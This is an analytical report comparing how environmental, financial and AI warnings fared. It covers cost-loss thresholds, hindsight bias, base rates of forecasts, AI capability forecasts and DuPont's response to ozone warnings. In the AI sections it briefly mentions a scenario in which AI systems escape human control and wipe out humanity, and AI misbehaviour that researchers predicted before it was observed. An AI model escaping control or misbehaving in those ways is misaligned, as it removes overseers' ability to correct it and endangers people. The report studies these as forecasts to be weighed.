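# Do vindicated warnings change what AI developers do? A comparison with environmental and financial warnings

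## How to judge a warning before its outcome is known

Companies that build advanced AI, like governments facing pollution or investors facing a credit bubble, hear warnings of serious harm well before anyone can know which ones are right. It is an open question whether these companies behave differently after a warning proves correct. The usual symbol of the ignored warning is Cassandra, the Trojan princess in Greek myth whom the gods cursed to see the future but be ignored.

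The myth of Cassandra makes judging a warning look easier than it is. Its audience knows from the start that she is right, so the Trojans look like fools. People who receive a real warning don't know whether it is right. They have a claim, some reasons for it and the cost of acting on it, and usually several other people with other claims want the same money.

A *warning* is a reasoned statement, public or internal, that a specific harm is likely enough to justify action now. An odd instrument reading becomes a warning only when someone states what harm it points to and why that calls for action. *How to warn* (Meyer and Otto, 2016) makes this distinction between signs and warnings for forecasts of war and mass atrocity. A warning is *vindicated* when the harm it described has occurred, or someone has demonstrated it, by roughly the route described. If an analyst predicts that a bank will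 collapse through fraud and an earthquake destroys it instead, the warning is not vindicated. A *false alarm* is a warning of a harm that would not have occurred even if nobody had acted. A *miss* is a harm that occurred without a warning, or after a warning on which nobody acted.

It is often harder to tell whether anyone heeded a warning than whether it came true, because organisations respond to warnings in many ways, some of them only symbolic. A warning was *acted on before damage* only if somebody took a measure that required substantial sacrifice, was traceable to the warning, and came before the main harm. A statement of concern fails this test because it requires very little sacrifice. A new rule adopted after the main harm also fails, even if it is sincere.

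### When acting is worth the cost

Someone who receives a warning may or may not act, and the harm may or may not be coming. Let L be the loss if the harm occurs, C the cost of a protective measure, and e the share of the loss that the measure prevents.

| | Harm is coming unless someone acts | No harm is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Pay C, still lose (1 − e)L | Pay C (false alarm) |
| Do not act | Lose L (miss) | Pay nothing |

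If p is the probability of harm, a person who does nothing expects to lose pL. A person who acts loses C for certain and expects to lose another p(1 − e)L. Acting has the lower expected loss when C + p(1 − e)L < pL, which simplifies to p × e × L > C. The *action threshold* is therefore the probability C/(eL).

Suppose a precaution costs 10 and would avert 60% of a harm that would cost 200, saving 120. The threshold for acting is then a probability of 10/120, or about 8%. At that probability, twelve precautions cost 120 and on average one of them averts a loss of 120, so acting and not acting come out even. At any higher probability, acting is the better policy, even though close to eleven in twelve such warnings may come to nothing.

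Meteorologists have used a version of this rule, with e set at 1, for about a century. Richardson derives it in *Predictability and economic value* and collects ratios of cost to loss from earlier studies: 0.03 for protecting drying raisins and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. A road authority with a ratio of 0.125 should grit its roads when the chance of ice reaches one in eight, even though seven in eight trips made at exactly that chance will be unnecessary.

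Richardson stresses that the threshold depends on who is deciding, so the same forecast can justify action by one person and inaction by another. This is a problem when the decision-maker would not bear the whole loss. If a company in the example above would suffer only 50 of the 200, its threshold rises from one in twelve to one in three. A warning with a probability of 20% then justifies action for society but not for the company, even if everyone there believes it.

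The rule is limited because it assumes that all consequences can be measured on one numerical scale and that the decision-maker cares only about the average outcome over many occasions. A catastrophe that can happen only once has no long run to average over, and anyone averse to that kind of gamble will want to act at a lower probability. The people arguing over a warning also often disagree about p itself by a factor of ten or more.

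### False alarms, misses and the moment to warn

The formula doesn't account for the possibility that people may tire of the false alarms a low threshold produces. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) treats the fable as a cost-loss problem. Responding to a cry takes six villagers an hour each at $10 an hour, or $60, and a wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each, or $600, so the ratio of cost to loss is 0.1. The boy should therefore cry wolf when the chance of a wolf is at least 10%, even though up to nine in ten of his cries could then be wrong. The villagers stopped responding after two or three false alarms, although, as Meadows points out, the story does include a real wolf.

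Roulston and Smith then let compliance fall as warnings become less certain. In their simplest version, the share of people who obey equals the probability at which the forecaster starts to warn. For a precaution that costs very little, this raises the best threshold from near zero to about 58%, close to the 60% that Britain's Met Office was using for early warnings of severe weather. The shape of the compliance curve is an assumption, and they say the real relationship is poorly understood. But if false alarms do make people less likely to comply, a sensible forecaster will sometimes not warn of a danger worth acting on, accepting more misses so that people believe the warnings they do get.

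Timing complicates the choice further. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) models an intelligence analyst who must decide in each period whether to alert a commander or wait for better information. The analyst updates the probabilities of the adversary's possible positions, projects them forward to estimate when an attack could arrive, and compares the expected loss from alerting now with that from alerting later. An early alert may disrupt training unnecessarily, while one that leaves too little time to respond counts as a miss even if it is correct.

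They tried the model on the days before Japan attacked the US fleet at Pearl Harbor, on the Hawaiian island of Oahu, on 7 December 1941. American listening stations had picked up no signals from the Japanese carriers since 26 November. The model initially gives Manila Bay in the Philippines about an 86% chance of being the target, and Oahu less than 10%. Continued radio silence makes an approach to Oahu gradually more plausible, but even on 6 December the calculated chance of an attack there within a week is only 2.5%. They assumed that a surprise strike would be 100,000 times as harmful as an alert, and that two days' lead time was needed. On those assumptions, the best date for an Oahu alert is 2 December, even though the near-term probability of an attack there was then too small to show on their chart.

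The result depends mostly on those costs, and Blum and Paté-Cornell concede that only their own sense of history supports the values. They also assume that a crisis will come eventually, so an alert can be premature but never truly false. That assumption removes the hardest part of judging a warning about a danger that may not exist. Still, the example shows that an analyst could have been right to raise the alarm over Oahu while reasonably believing, on the evidence, that an attack there was improbable.

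### Why outcomes are poor judges of decisions

If the carriers had sailed for Manila, that same alert would have looked foolish, even though the evidence and reasoning behind it would have been identical. Part of the problem is *hindsight bias*, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how likely it was beforehand.

In the classic 1975 demonstration, *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted 2003), Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the British war against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and four possible endings. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence presenting one of the endings as true, a different ending for each group. Everyone then estimated the probability of all four endings. Six runs of the experiment yielded 24 comparisons, and in every one the students who had been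 told that an ending happened rated it more likely than the uninformed group did, by 10.8 percentage points on average. In one run, the uninformed group put the probability of a British victory at 34%, while the group told that the British had won put it at 57%.

Asking people to set the outcome aside hardly helped. The average gap was still 9.2 points when Fischhoff told students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and 8.7 points when he asked them to guess what uninformed students had answered. Investigators do something close to that second task when they ask, after a disaster, what the managers should have seen.

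Fischhoff grants that some revision after the event is legitimate, since an outcome can teach an observer something about the odds. Later researchers disagree about how strong the bias is in this kind of experiment. The replication database behind FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication and two failed ones. Chen and colleagues (2021) ran the successful one, with 890 participants, and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of 0.12. However, the case for the bias no longer rests on the short passages used in these experiments. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports it across a wide range of experimental and real-world settings, and finds that cautioning people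 about it has no discernible effect. Helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might reduce it more.

Another error is made earlier, when choosing cases. *Selection on the outcome* means studying only warnings already known to have been right, which leaves out the ones that were wrong. Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism official, and R. P. Eddy collected cases of experts who had foreseen disasters and been ignored. One was Ivor van Heerden, who concluded before Hurricane Katrina that the New Orleans levees were inadequate. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke argues that these experts and the issues they warn about share traits that should let officials distinguish them from baseless alarmists in advance. Such cases alone cannot establish that. Suppose three quarters of the vindicated experts had bosses with an agenda to protect.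 That would help identify the next one only if the share were lower among experts whose predicted disasters never happened. A reader commenting on the article made much the same objection, saying that anyone could start a blog for every major city, forecast a severe downturn in each, and be right about a few.

The political scientist Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed how badly choosing cases by their outcome can mislead researchers. Scholars had looked at a few fast-growing economies, noticed that their governments all kept labour unions weak, and concluded that repressing labour helped growth. Within East Asia, differences in repression statistically accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. Across a much wider set of developing countries, they accounted for 7%, and more repression was associated with slightly slower growth. Case studies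 of environmental warnings can be skewed in a similar way. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) acknowledges that most of its cases are early warnings that led to no preventive action, and it added an analysis of 88 alleged false alarms to fill the gap.

One success may even count against a forecaster. Denrell and Fang's *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) studied economists' predictions in a Wall Street Journal survey. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, the economists who had got a bold call right were the worst forecasters over the long term. Sung Won Sohn, one of the few to foresee a burst of high inflation, had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous periods. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that extreme outcomes are rare, so people who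 weigh all the evidence seldom predict them, while people who overreact to signals predict them more often and are occasionally right. A less accurate forecaster can still be useful when a missed event does many times as much harm as a false alarm, so a bold warning from someone with a poor average record may still meet the action threshold.

Warnings that people heeded suffer the opposite distortion, because they can look wrong when the harm is prevented. Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet’s Paradox* (2025) asks how much credit the captain of the Titanic would have received for avoiding the iceberg. It also mentions a critic who cited the ozone warnings of the 1980s as exaggeration, although an international treaty was among the reasons the damage stayed limited. If half of a set of warnings are correct, and everyone acts on them with measures that entirely prevent 60% of the harms that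 were coming, harm follows only 20% of the warnings. Counting every warning without a resulting harm as a failure would put the failure rate at 80%, when only 50% were false alarms. A fair count has to estimate what would have happened without the measures, and such estimates are rarely as firm as a list of disasters. For the same reason, demonstrating a harm can vindicate a warning even where action stopped the harm from running its course.

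### Warnings to AI developers, and the evidence that bears on them

*Developers* are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the warnings they receive concern *agents*, AI models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction. A developer's *safety framework* is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The framework may set *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability that trigger stricter safeguards. Because the developer sets these in advance, outsiders can compare what it later does with what it committed to do, before anyone knows whether a disaster will follow. A *warning shot* is a limited but real incident that shows a larger danger is possible. It can confirm part of a warning while there is still time to prevent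 the main harm, so the developer's response is about as direct a test as the subject allows of whether vindicated warnings change what developers do.

Other evidence helps in interpreting that conduct. Counts of past warnings can supply a *base rate*, the share of all comparable warnings that harm followed, provided the warnings were not selected by their outcomes. Case histories of environmental and financial warnings add what officials knew at the time, what they stood to lose by acting, and when they acted, but a few well-documented disasters cannot establish how common any of this is. Experiments and before-and-after studies come closest to separating a warning's effect from other changes, though usually with smaller stakes and over shorter periods. The record for AI developers themselves, which runs to December 2026, is short and depends heavily on what the companies chose to disclose.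 The outcomes of many of the gravest warnings in it are still unknown.

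## How often warnings about the environment, markets and AI have come true

To learn how often warnings come true, a researcher has to choose a list of them before looking up the outcomes. The few researchers who have done this used very different lists. Some started from regulations that critics called needless, others from predictions of disaster by a specific date. In finance, researchers mostly counted danger signs, such as every time an industry's shares doubled, rather than warnings people gave. Much of the disagreement between their results comes from these starting points.

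### Alleged false alarms about health and the environment

Critics of environmental regulation often complain that governments regulate risks that turn out not to exist. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) examined this complaint in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They collected 88 alleged false alarms by searching the literature and interviewing experts on regulation. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if a regulator had taken a binding measure against the suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the activity did not pose that risk.

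Four cases qualified as false alarms. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture decided to have extra maize planted because it wrongly expected the crop disease Southern corn leaf blight to return. In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu that never spread. In 1977 it required labels on the sweetener saccharin because it believed saccharin caused cancer in people. The fourth case was the US Food and Drug Administration's reluctance to allow food irradiation, which kills germs.

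In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a later chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner classify the other 84 cases. They judged the risk to be real in about a third of the 88. One of these was acid rain, which two books had dismissed as little or no threat to American forests, although a federal research programme found damage to high-altitude spruce and fir. In another third, such as brain cancer from mobile phones, they thought the evidence was too uncertain to judge. The rest fell into smaller groups. In some cases, no regulator had acted. In others, the critics had considered only one of several risks, such as when they defended nuclear power on its accident record and left out radioactive waste. There were also cases where removing one danger would have created another. For example, nitrites in bacon can form carcinogens but also prevent botulism.

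The 88 cases are the ones that critics complained about, and nobody has counted how many other warnings regulators acted on in the same decades, so four in 88 (about 5%) is not a false-alarm rate. Hansen and Tickner come close to treating it as one when they conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with misses. The misses don't give a rate either, because the agency collected them for being misses.

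The definition also leaves out some clear false alarms. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism. Large studies later found no link. Hansen and Tickner do not count this case, because health agencies never stopped recommending the vaccine. But British parents acted on the warning, and vaccination rates fell.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also criticized the study, arguing that Hansen and colleagues had called risks real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, Cox said they had treated deliberately cautious upper estimates as true values and statistical associations as known causes. Such a method can label even a non-existent risk as real, which would be another reason why the study found so few false alarms.

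The share of false alarms depends heavily on how the uncertain cases are counted. The "real" and "uncertain" groups each hold about 29 of the 88 cases, and this rough calculation assumes, for simplicity, that regulators acted in all of them. If the uncertain group is left out, 4 of 33 cases are false alarms, or 12%. If every uncertain case turned out to be harmless, the share would be 33 of 62, just over half, and anyone persuaded by Cox would put it higher still. So even among the regulations that critics singled out, the study does not show whether false alarms are a small minority or the majority.

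A warning that proves false may still have been worth acting on. The swine flu programme had a budget of $135 million, and the flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States about $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent half of a loss that size, the programme was worth its budget when the chance of a pandemic was above about 7%. Officials had some grounds for a higher estimate, because they believed that a major epidemic had followed the appearance of every new flu strain. The calculation leaves out the deaths that the vaccination campaign caused. It also leaves out one adviser's more cautious proposal to make the vaccine and store it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, though other officials thought that distribution would then take too long.

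### Deadlines for catastrophe and projections of temperature

Two counts of climate forecasts give almost opposite results. For the first, *Apocalypse Now? Communicating Extreme Forecasts*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) collected 79 predictions, made from about 1970 onwards, that climate change would bring catastrophe by a stated date. By the end of 2020, 48 of those dates had passed without the predicted catastrophe. About 43% of the predictions did not mention uncertainty.

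Hausfather and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 projections of global average temperature published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with it. A projection can fail because the model is wrong about how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases or because the modellers misjudge future emissions, and only the first is a mistake about the climate. After Hausfather and colleagues corrected for errors in the assumed emissions, 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations. The best-known projection to miss, published by the NASA scientist James Hansen in 1988, overstated later warming by about half. This was largely because emissions of methane and of ozone-destroying chemicals, which governments had since restricted by treaty, grew more slowly than he assumed.

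The gap between none out of 48 and 14 out of 17 can be explained by what went into each list and how the predictions were tested. Rode and Fischbeck included only extreme predictions, and extreme outcomes are rare, whereas modellers publish their projections whether or not the results are alarming. Temperature also rises gradually, so a projection can be slightly wrong and still useful, but a catastrophe predicted for 2015 has either happened by then or not.

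Some of the deadlines were also impossible to check. In 2009 Prince Charles, one of the repeat forecasters in the set, gave the world 96 months to avert irretrievable collapse. The deadline passed in 2017 without a collapse, but it was a deadline for acting, and a point of no return can pass without anyone noticing. His warning can be defended on those grounds, but a warning that no observation could contradict gives its audience little reason to act by one date rather than another.

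A list of predicted apocalypses can never include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. But people would survive mass famine or the flooding of cities, so the lack of successes on the list does count against those forecasts. Someone who heard the whole range of climate warnings in 1990 would have been right to believe the temperature projections and to distrust anyone who put a date on the collapse of civilisation.

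### What followed booms in share prices

Warnings about share prices are easier to test, because crashes have happened many times and researchers can define a crash with a number. Studies show how often warnings would have been right if someone had given one every time a particular sign appeared.

Someone who predicted a crash after every boom in a national stock market would usually have been wrong. *Bubble Investing* (Goetzmann, 2015) assembled annual returns for some 40 countries from 1900 onwards, 3,514 market-years in all. In 58 of them, a market more than doubled after inflation. Four of those 58 markets (6.9%) halved in the following year and ten (17%) halved within five years, while thirteen doubled again within five years. Slower booms were even weaker signs of a crash. Markets doubled over three years on 346 occasions, including the American booms of the 1920s and 1990s, and 9.8%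 of those markets halved within the next five years, compared with 8.4% after any three-year period.

Goetzmann included markets that war or revolution had closed, and counted an expropriated market as a 99% loss. The main weakness is that most of the 58 one-year booms happened in emerging markets, or in Germany and Japan around the Second World War, so they may be a poor guide to a boom in a large, stable economy.

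Steep price rises in a single industry are a much stronger sign of a coming crash. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) responds to the economist Eugene Fama, who had argued that nobody has found a systematic way to identify bubbles. The paper identifies 40 cases since 1928 in which the shares of a US industry rose by at least 100% in two years, both in absolute terms and relative to the market. In 21 of them the industry then crashed, which the paper defines as a fall of 40% or more from any point in the next two years. Greenwood, Shleifer and You repeated the analysis for other countries and for other sizes of run-up.

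| Two-year rise of at least | US run-ups | Crashed | Run-ups abroad | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 153 | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 74 | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |
| Any two-year period | | 14% | | 24% |

Some of the gap between these figures and Goetzmann's comes from different definitions of a crash. Suppose an index stands at 100 when a boom first becomes noticeable, climbs to 150 and then falls to 90. Greenwood and colleagues would record a crash because the index fell 40% from its peak. Goetzmann would not, because it ended only 10% below its level when the boom became noticeable.

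The same example shows why a good crash warning can be worth little to an investor. The 21 industries that crashed lost 42% on average over the two years after the sign appeared, and the 19 that did not crash gained 46%. The average return over all 40 was about zero, the same as the wider market's over those periods. An investor who switched into the wider market at the first sign therefore gained nothing on average, even though more than half the industries crashed. Even the industries that crashed rose by another 30% or so, over about six months, before they fell. Greenwood and colleagues mention that Robert Shiller drew attention to high American share prices in December 1996, and that prices doubled before they fell.

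They did find features that helped separate the run-ups that crashed from the rest. Crashes were more likely when volatility had risen, when many firms were issuing new shares, when the newest firms had gained most and when the price rise had been abrupt. Heavy trading did not help tell them apart, because it accompanied both kinds of run-up. With 40 cases and a dozen or so features to try, some would look useful by chance, but at least five still predicted returns after a statistical correction for this. The cases are also not fully independent, since eight of the 21 crashes belong to two manias, those of the late 1920s and the late 1990s.

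More recent work disputes whether a boom points specifically to a crash. *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024* (Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler, 2026) extended the industry test to 2024, repeated it on data from 1871 to 1938, and found results close to the original ones. But among industries that had doubled within a single year, it found that both a crash and a further boom had become more likely, which would make a boom a sign of large price moves in either direction. Greenwood and colleagues had found no such balance after two-year run-ups. Only 18% of US industries that rose by 100% went on to another large gain, and the share was lower after the steepest rises. The disagreement matters a great deal to an investor deciding whether to sell. A bank deciding how much capital to hold should worry either way, since it needs to survive a crash even if a further boom was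 equally likely.

There may never be enough cases to settle the question for the American market as a whole. Goetzmann and colleagues found only 65 three-year windows since 1792, measured monthly, in which the market doubled. Within the next five years, it doubled again after seven of these windows and lost the entire gain after ten. Because the windows overlap, each count may reflect only one or two separate events, and Goetzmann and colleagues suggest treating any odds calculated from such numbers as anecdotal.

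By these figures, anyone who predicted a crash after every 100% rise in a US industry would have been right more than half the time without knowing anything about the industries. Someone famous for calling one crash may also have a poor overall record, as did the economists Denrell and Fang studied. Investors would do better to ask which sign the person relied on and how often a crash has followed it.

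### Credit booms and the cost of acting on them

The danger sign is more useful for predicting financial crises, which worry governments more than a fall in one industry's shares does. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) found that after credit and asset prices had both grown quickly over the same three years, a crisis began within the next three years about 40% of the time. The figure was about 7% in normal times, when neither was growing unusually fast.

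Advisor Perspectives' *Financial Crises Are Predictable* (2022) describes data from 42 countries between 1950 and 2016. A country was in the "red zone" for business lending if, over three years, its business credit growth was in the top fifth of the sample and its stock market returns were in the top third. A parallel measure for households uses household credit and house prices.

Whether 40% is high enough to act on depends on the remedy. In a made-up but plausible case, a crisis would cost a country 10% of a year's national income, and stricter lending rules would cost 0.5% and prevent a quarter of the damage. The rules would then save 2.5% of income if a crisis came, so the action threshold is a 20% chance of crisis (0.5/2.5). In the red zone, the expected saving is 1% of income, twice the cost. In normal times it is less than 0.2%, so the rules are not worth having. A government that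 tightened lending only in the red zone would do so needlessly about six times in ten, but would still save money on average.

The same warning would no longer justify the rules if they prevented only a tenth of the damage, because the threshold would then rise to 50%. The study measures how often crises follow credit booms, not how much any particular remedy would help. Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues nonetheless conclude that their evidence favours policies that restrain credit booms.

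The cut-offs also come from the whole period up to 2016, so a regulator in 1980 could not have known exactly where the red zone began. And crises spread across borders, as in 2008, so the 42 countries are not 42 separate tests. Still, the difference between 40% and 7% is large, and this is probably the available base rate for severe harms that a decision-maker could use most directly.

### Forecasts of what AI can do

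Warnings about AI usually rest on a forecast that AI systems will soon be able to do something they cannot do yet, and researchers can score such forecasts for accuracy. In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Some came from a forecasting panel that included AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on geopolitical questions). Todd, a writer on AI who had expected faster progress than most, was also on the panel and scored his own forecasts too.

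| What was forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working hours | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
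| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that taking what the leaders expected within six months, and allowing six to 18 months for it, would have produced good forecasts. Most of the forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by this point.

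Some forecasts were too high. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) cites a survey whose respondents expected AI to score 88% by the end of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but the best score was 81%. The same respondents underestimated the AI companies' revenue by about half.

The larger problem with Todd's exercise is that the rows of the table are not separate tests. He explains that early in 2025 nobody could tell whether a recent acceleration in AI would last. It did, so forecasters who had expected a return to the older, slower trend were wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue all at once, which is closer to one large mistake than to six. The forecasts also cover a period of fast progress, when anyone who always expects fast progress will seem to have good judgment. Todd also chose the forecasts, although he included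 his own bad ones, such as a 7% chance that AI would solve a major mathematical problem by the end of 2027.

Scoring a detailed scenario avoids some of this, because the forecasters have to commit to many dates in advance. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, describes how AI might develop up to the arrival of superhuman systems in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later stressed that 2027 was the single year they thought most likely, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

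Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, compared the pace of progress in its first year with their predictions. A score of 1 means that a measure moved as fast as predicted, and 0.5 means half as fast. By February 2026 the overall score was about 0.65. At that pace, a development the scenario placed one year away would take about 18 months. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead, at $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. The best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified was well behind, at 74.5% in mid-2025 against a predicted 85%.

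Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions and are open about the room for choice this gave them. The length of coding task that AI could complete was growing 1.04 times as fast as the forecasting model behind the scenario predicted, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they originally published, which contained an error. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have raised the overall figure from about 0.65 to 0.75.

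The grade rose during 2026. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace of AI progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that the world had overtaken the scenario on one important measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI's contribution accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. If both figures are right, AI was speeding up its own development five months ahead of the scenario. METR's range is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, but in August even the forecasters' most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of the size they inferred in November.

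*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median date for AI to take over the coding at a leading company had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August it was November 2027. Forecasters should revise their forecasts as new evidence arrives, but frequent revision makes it harder to say later which of them came true.

AI forecasters look much less accurate in a simple tally of hits and misses. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 12 of the most prominent public predictions. Five had come due by August 2026, and only one of those had come true, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses include Elon Musk's prediction of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five cases are very few, and they were selected for their prominence. The tally is also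 compatible with Todd's findings, because a company leader whose predicted dates are regularly six months too early misses nearly every deadline but is still a better guide than a panel whose dates are several years too late.

### Capability, catastrophe and the three records compared

A warning about AI predicts serious harm as well as new capabilities. In the darker of *AI 2027*'s two endings, AI systems that people no longer control wipe out humanity. Nobody can judge yet whether that prediction is right. The scenario came close on revenue and coding, but that does not vindicate its prediction of harm, just as an accurate temperature projection does not vindicate a predicted date for the collapse of civilisation.

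When a forecast about AI capabilities comes true, the estimated chance of disaster changes. Suppose that in 2024 someone gave a 20% chance to AI reaching some dangerous level of ability by 2028, and a 10% chance to disaster if it did. The chance of disaster by that route was then 2%. If AI reaches that level, the chance rises to 10%, although nothing has happened to test the 10% estimate. A precaution that is worth its cost only if the chance of disaster is at least 8% would then become worthwhile. So people who dismissed warnings about AI because they thought the technology was decades away now have a reason to reconsider, but those who expect companies to keep capable systems under control have much less reason to do so.

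Of the three severe harms, only financial crises have a usable base rate, because they recur. Dozens of countries have had credit booms, and many have had crises, so the 40% is an observed frequency. No comparable figure exists for climate collapse or an AI catastrophe. Applying the 40% to AI would be a mistake, because nothing about bank lending implies that AI should fail at the same rate.

None of the 48 dated predictions of climate catastrophe that Rode and Fischbeck counted came true on time. That record is a good reason to doubt anyone who is sure when an AI catastrophe will happen. It is weaker evidence about whether the danger exists, because the climate predictions failed even though the underlying science was mostly right. AI forecasts have also erred in a different direction. Most temperature projections were about right, and the dated climate catastrophes were predicted too early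 or never happened, while most AI forecasters, apart from company leaders, expected AI's abilities to arrive later than they did. A developer that discounted AI warnings by the usual failure rate for predictions of doom would therefore be discounting the danger as well as the date, when the record mainly justifies doubting the date.

Some warnings about AI fall between forecasts of capability and forecasts of catastrophe. They predict smaller harms, including kinds of AI misbehaviour that researchers predicted before anyone observed them. Whether these harms occur can become clear within a year or two, so the warnings can be scored, and developers have had time to respond to the ones that came true.

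## How environmental warnings were handled at the time

Case histories can show what people knew when a warning reached them and what they would have had to give up to act on it, provided the histories rely on what people said and did before the outcome. Counts of how often warnings come true leave out both. Five environmental cases have extensive records: the ozone layer, leaded petrol, the cod off Newfoundland, global warming, and the limits of population and resources. These cases are famous, so they are not a representative sample, but they include at least one warning that was wrong.

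### CFCs and the ozone layer

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California at Irvine, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could thin the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet radiation. CFCs were the standard gases in spray cans and refrigerators because they were cheap and nontoxic. Molina and Rowland argued that these gases drift up to the stratosphere and break down there, releasing chlorine. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. The scientist James Lovelock had already found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the atmosphere, but nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone.

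*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces how DuPont, the chemical company that owned more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, responded to warnings about CFCs. DuPont pledged to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, and it joined other producers in funding $3 million to $5 million of academic research. Meanwhile, it asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the results. A spokesman estimated that industries relying on CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed 200,000 people. CFCs last for decades in the atmosphere, so any released during the wait would go on destroying ozone long afterward.

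DuPont's customers acted before the government did. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols, and other consumer companies followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC aerosols. Federal agencies then proposed to phase out all non-essential aerosol uses, and the national ban took effect in 1978. Maxwell and Briscoe report that American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of it, while European governments rejected a ban and European producers kept selling. The warning therefore led to a costly ban when the evidence consisted of a theory and some computer models.

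Progress then stopped. In 1980, after the US National Academy of Sciences predicted an eventual ozone loss of 16%, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending the controls to other uses. But the Academy's reports of 1982 and 1983 lowered the estimate to between 2% and 4%. The Reagan administration had little sympathy for more regulation, the public had lost interest once the spray cans were gone, and DuPont stopped funding its research into substitutes, which no customer would buy while CFCs were cheaper. Anyone following the science in 1983 had good reason to think the danger was shrinking. The models of the time left out reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds above Antarctica, and nobody knew that those reactions mattered.

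In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. No one had predicted a loss so large or so fast, and researchers argued for two years over whether chlorine or some natural process was responsible. DuPont changed its position during this argument. In June 1986 two of its scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, ran models with up-to-date production figures, which showed that growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than replaced the lost aerosol sales. They found that continued growth would significantly deplete the ozone layer under almost every scenario they tried.

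That September DuPont published a statement supporting a worldwide limit on CFC emissions. The company still saw no immediate hazard at current emission levels, and pointed out that measurements showed no persistent change in total global ozone over 20 years. It accepted a limit on the grounds that nobody could specify a safe rate of growth and that finding one might take decades. In the 1970s DuPont had treated the same uncertainty as a reason to wait.

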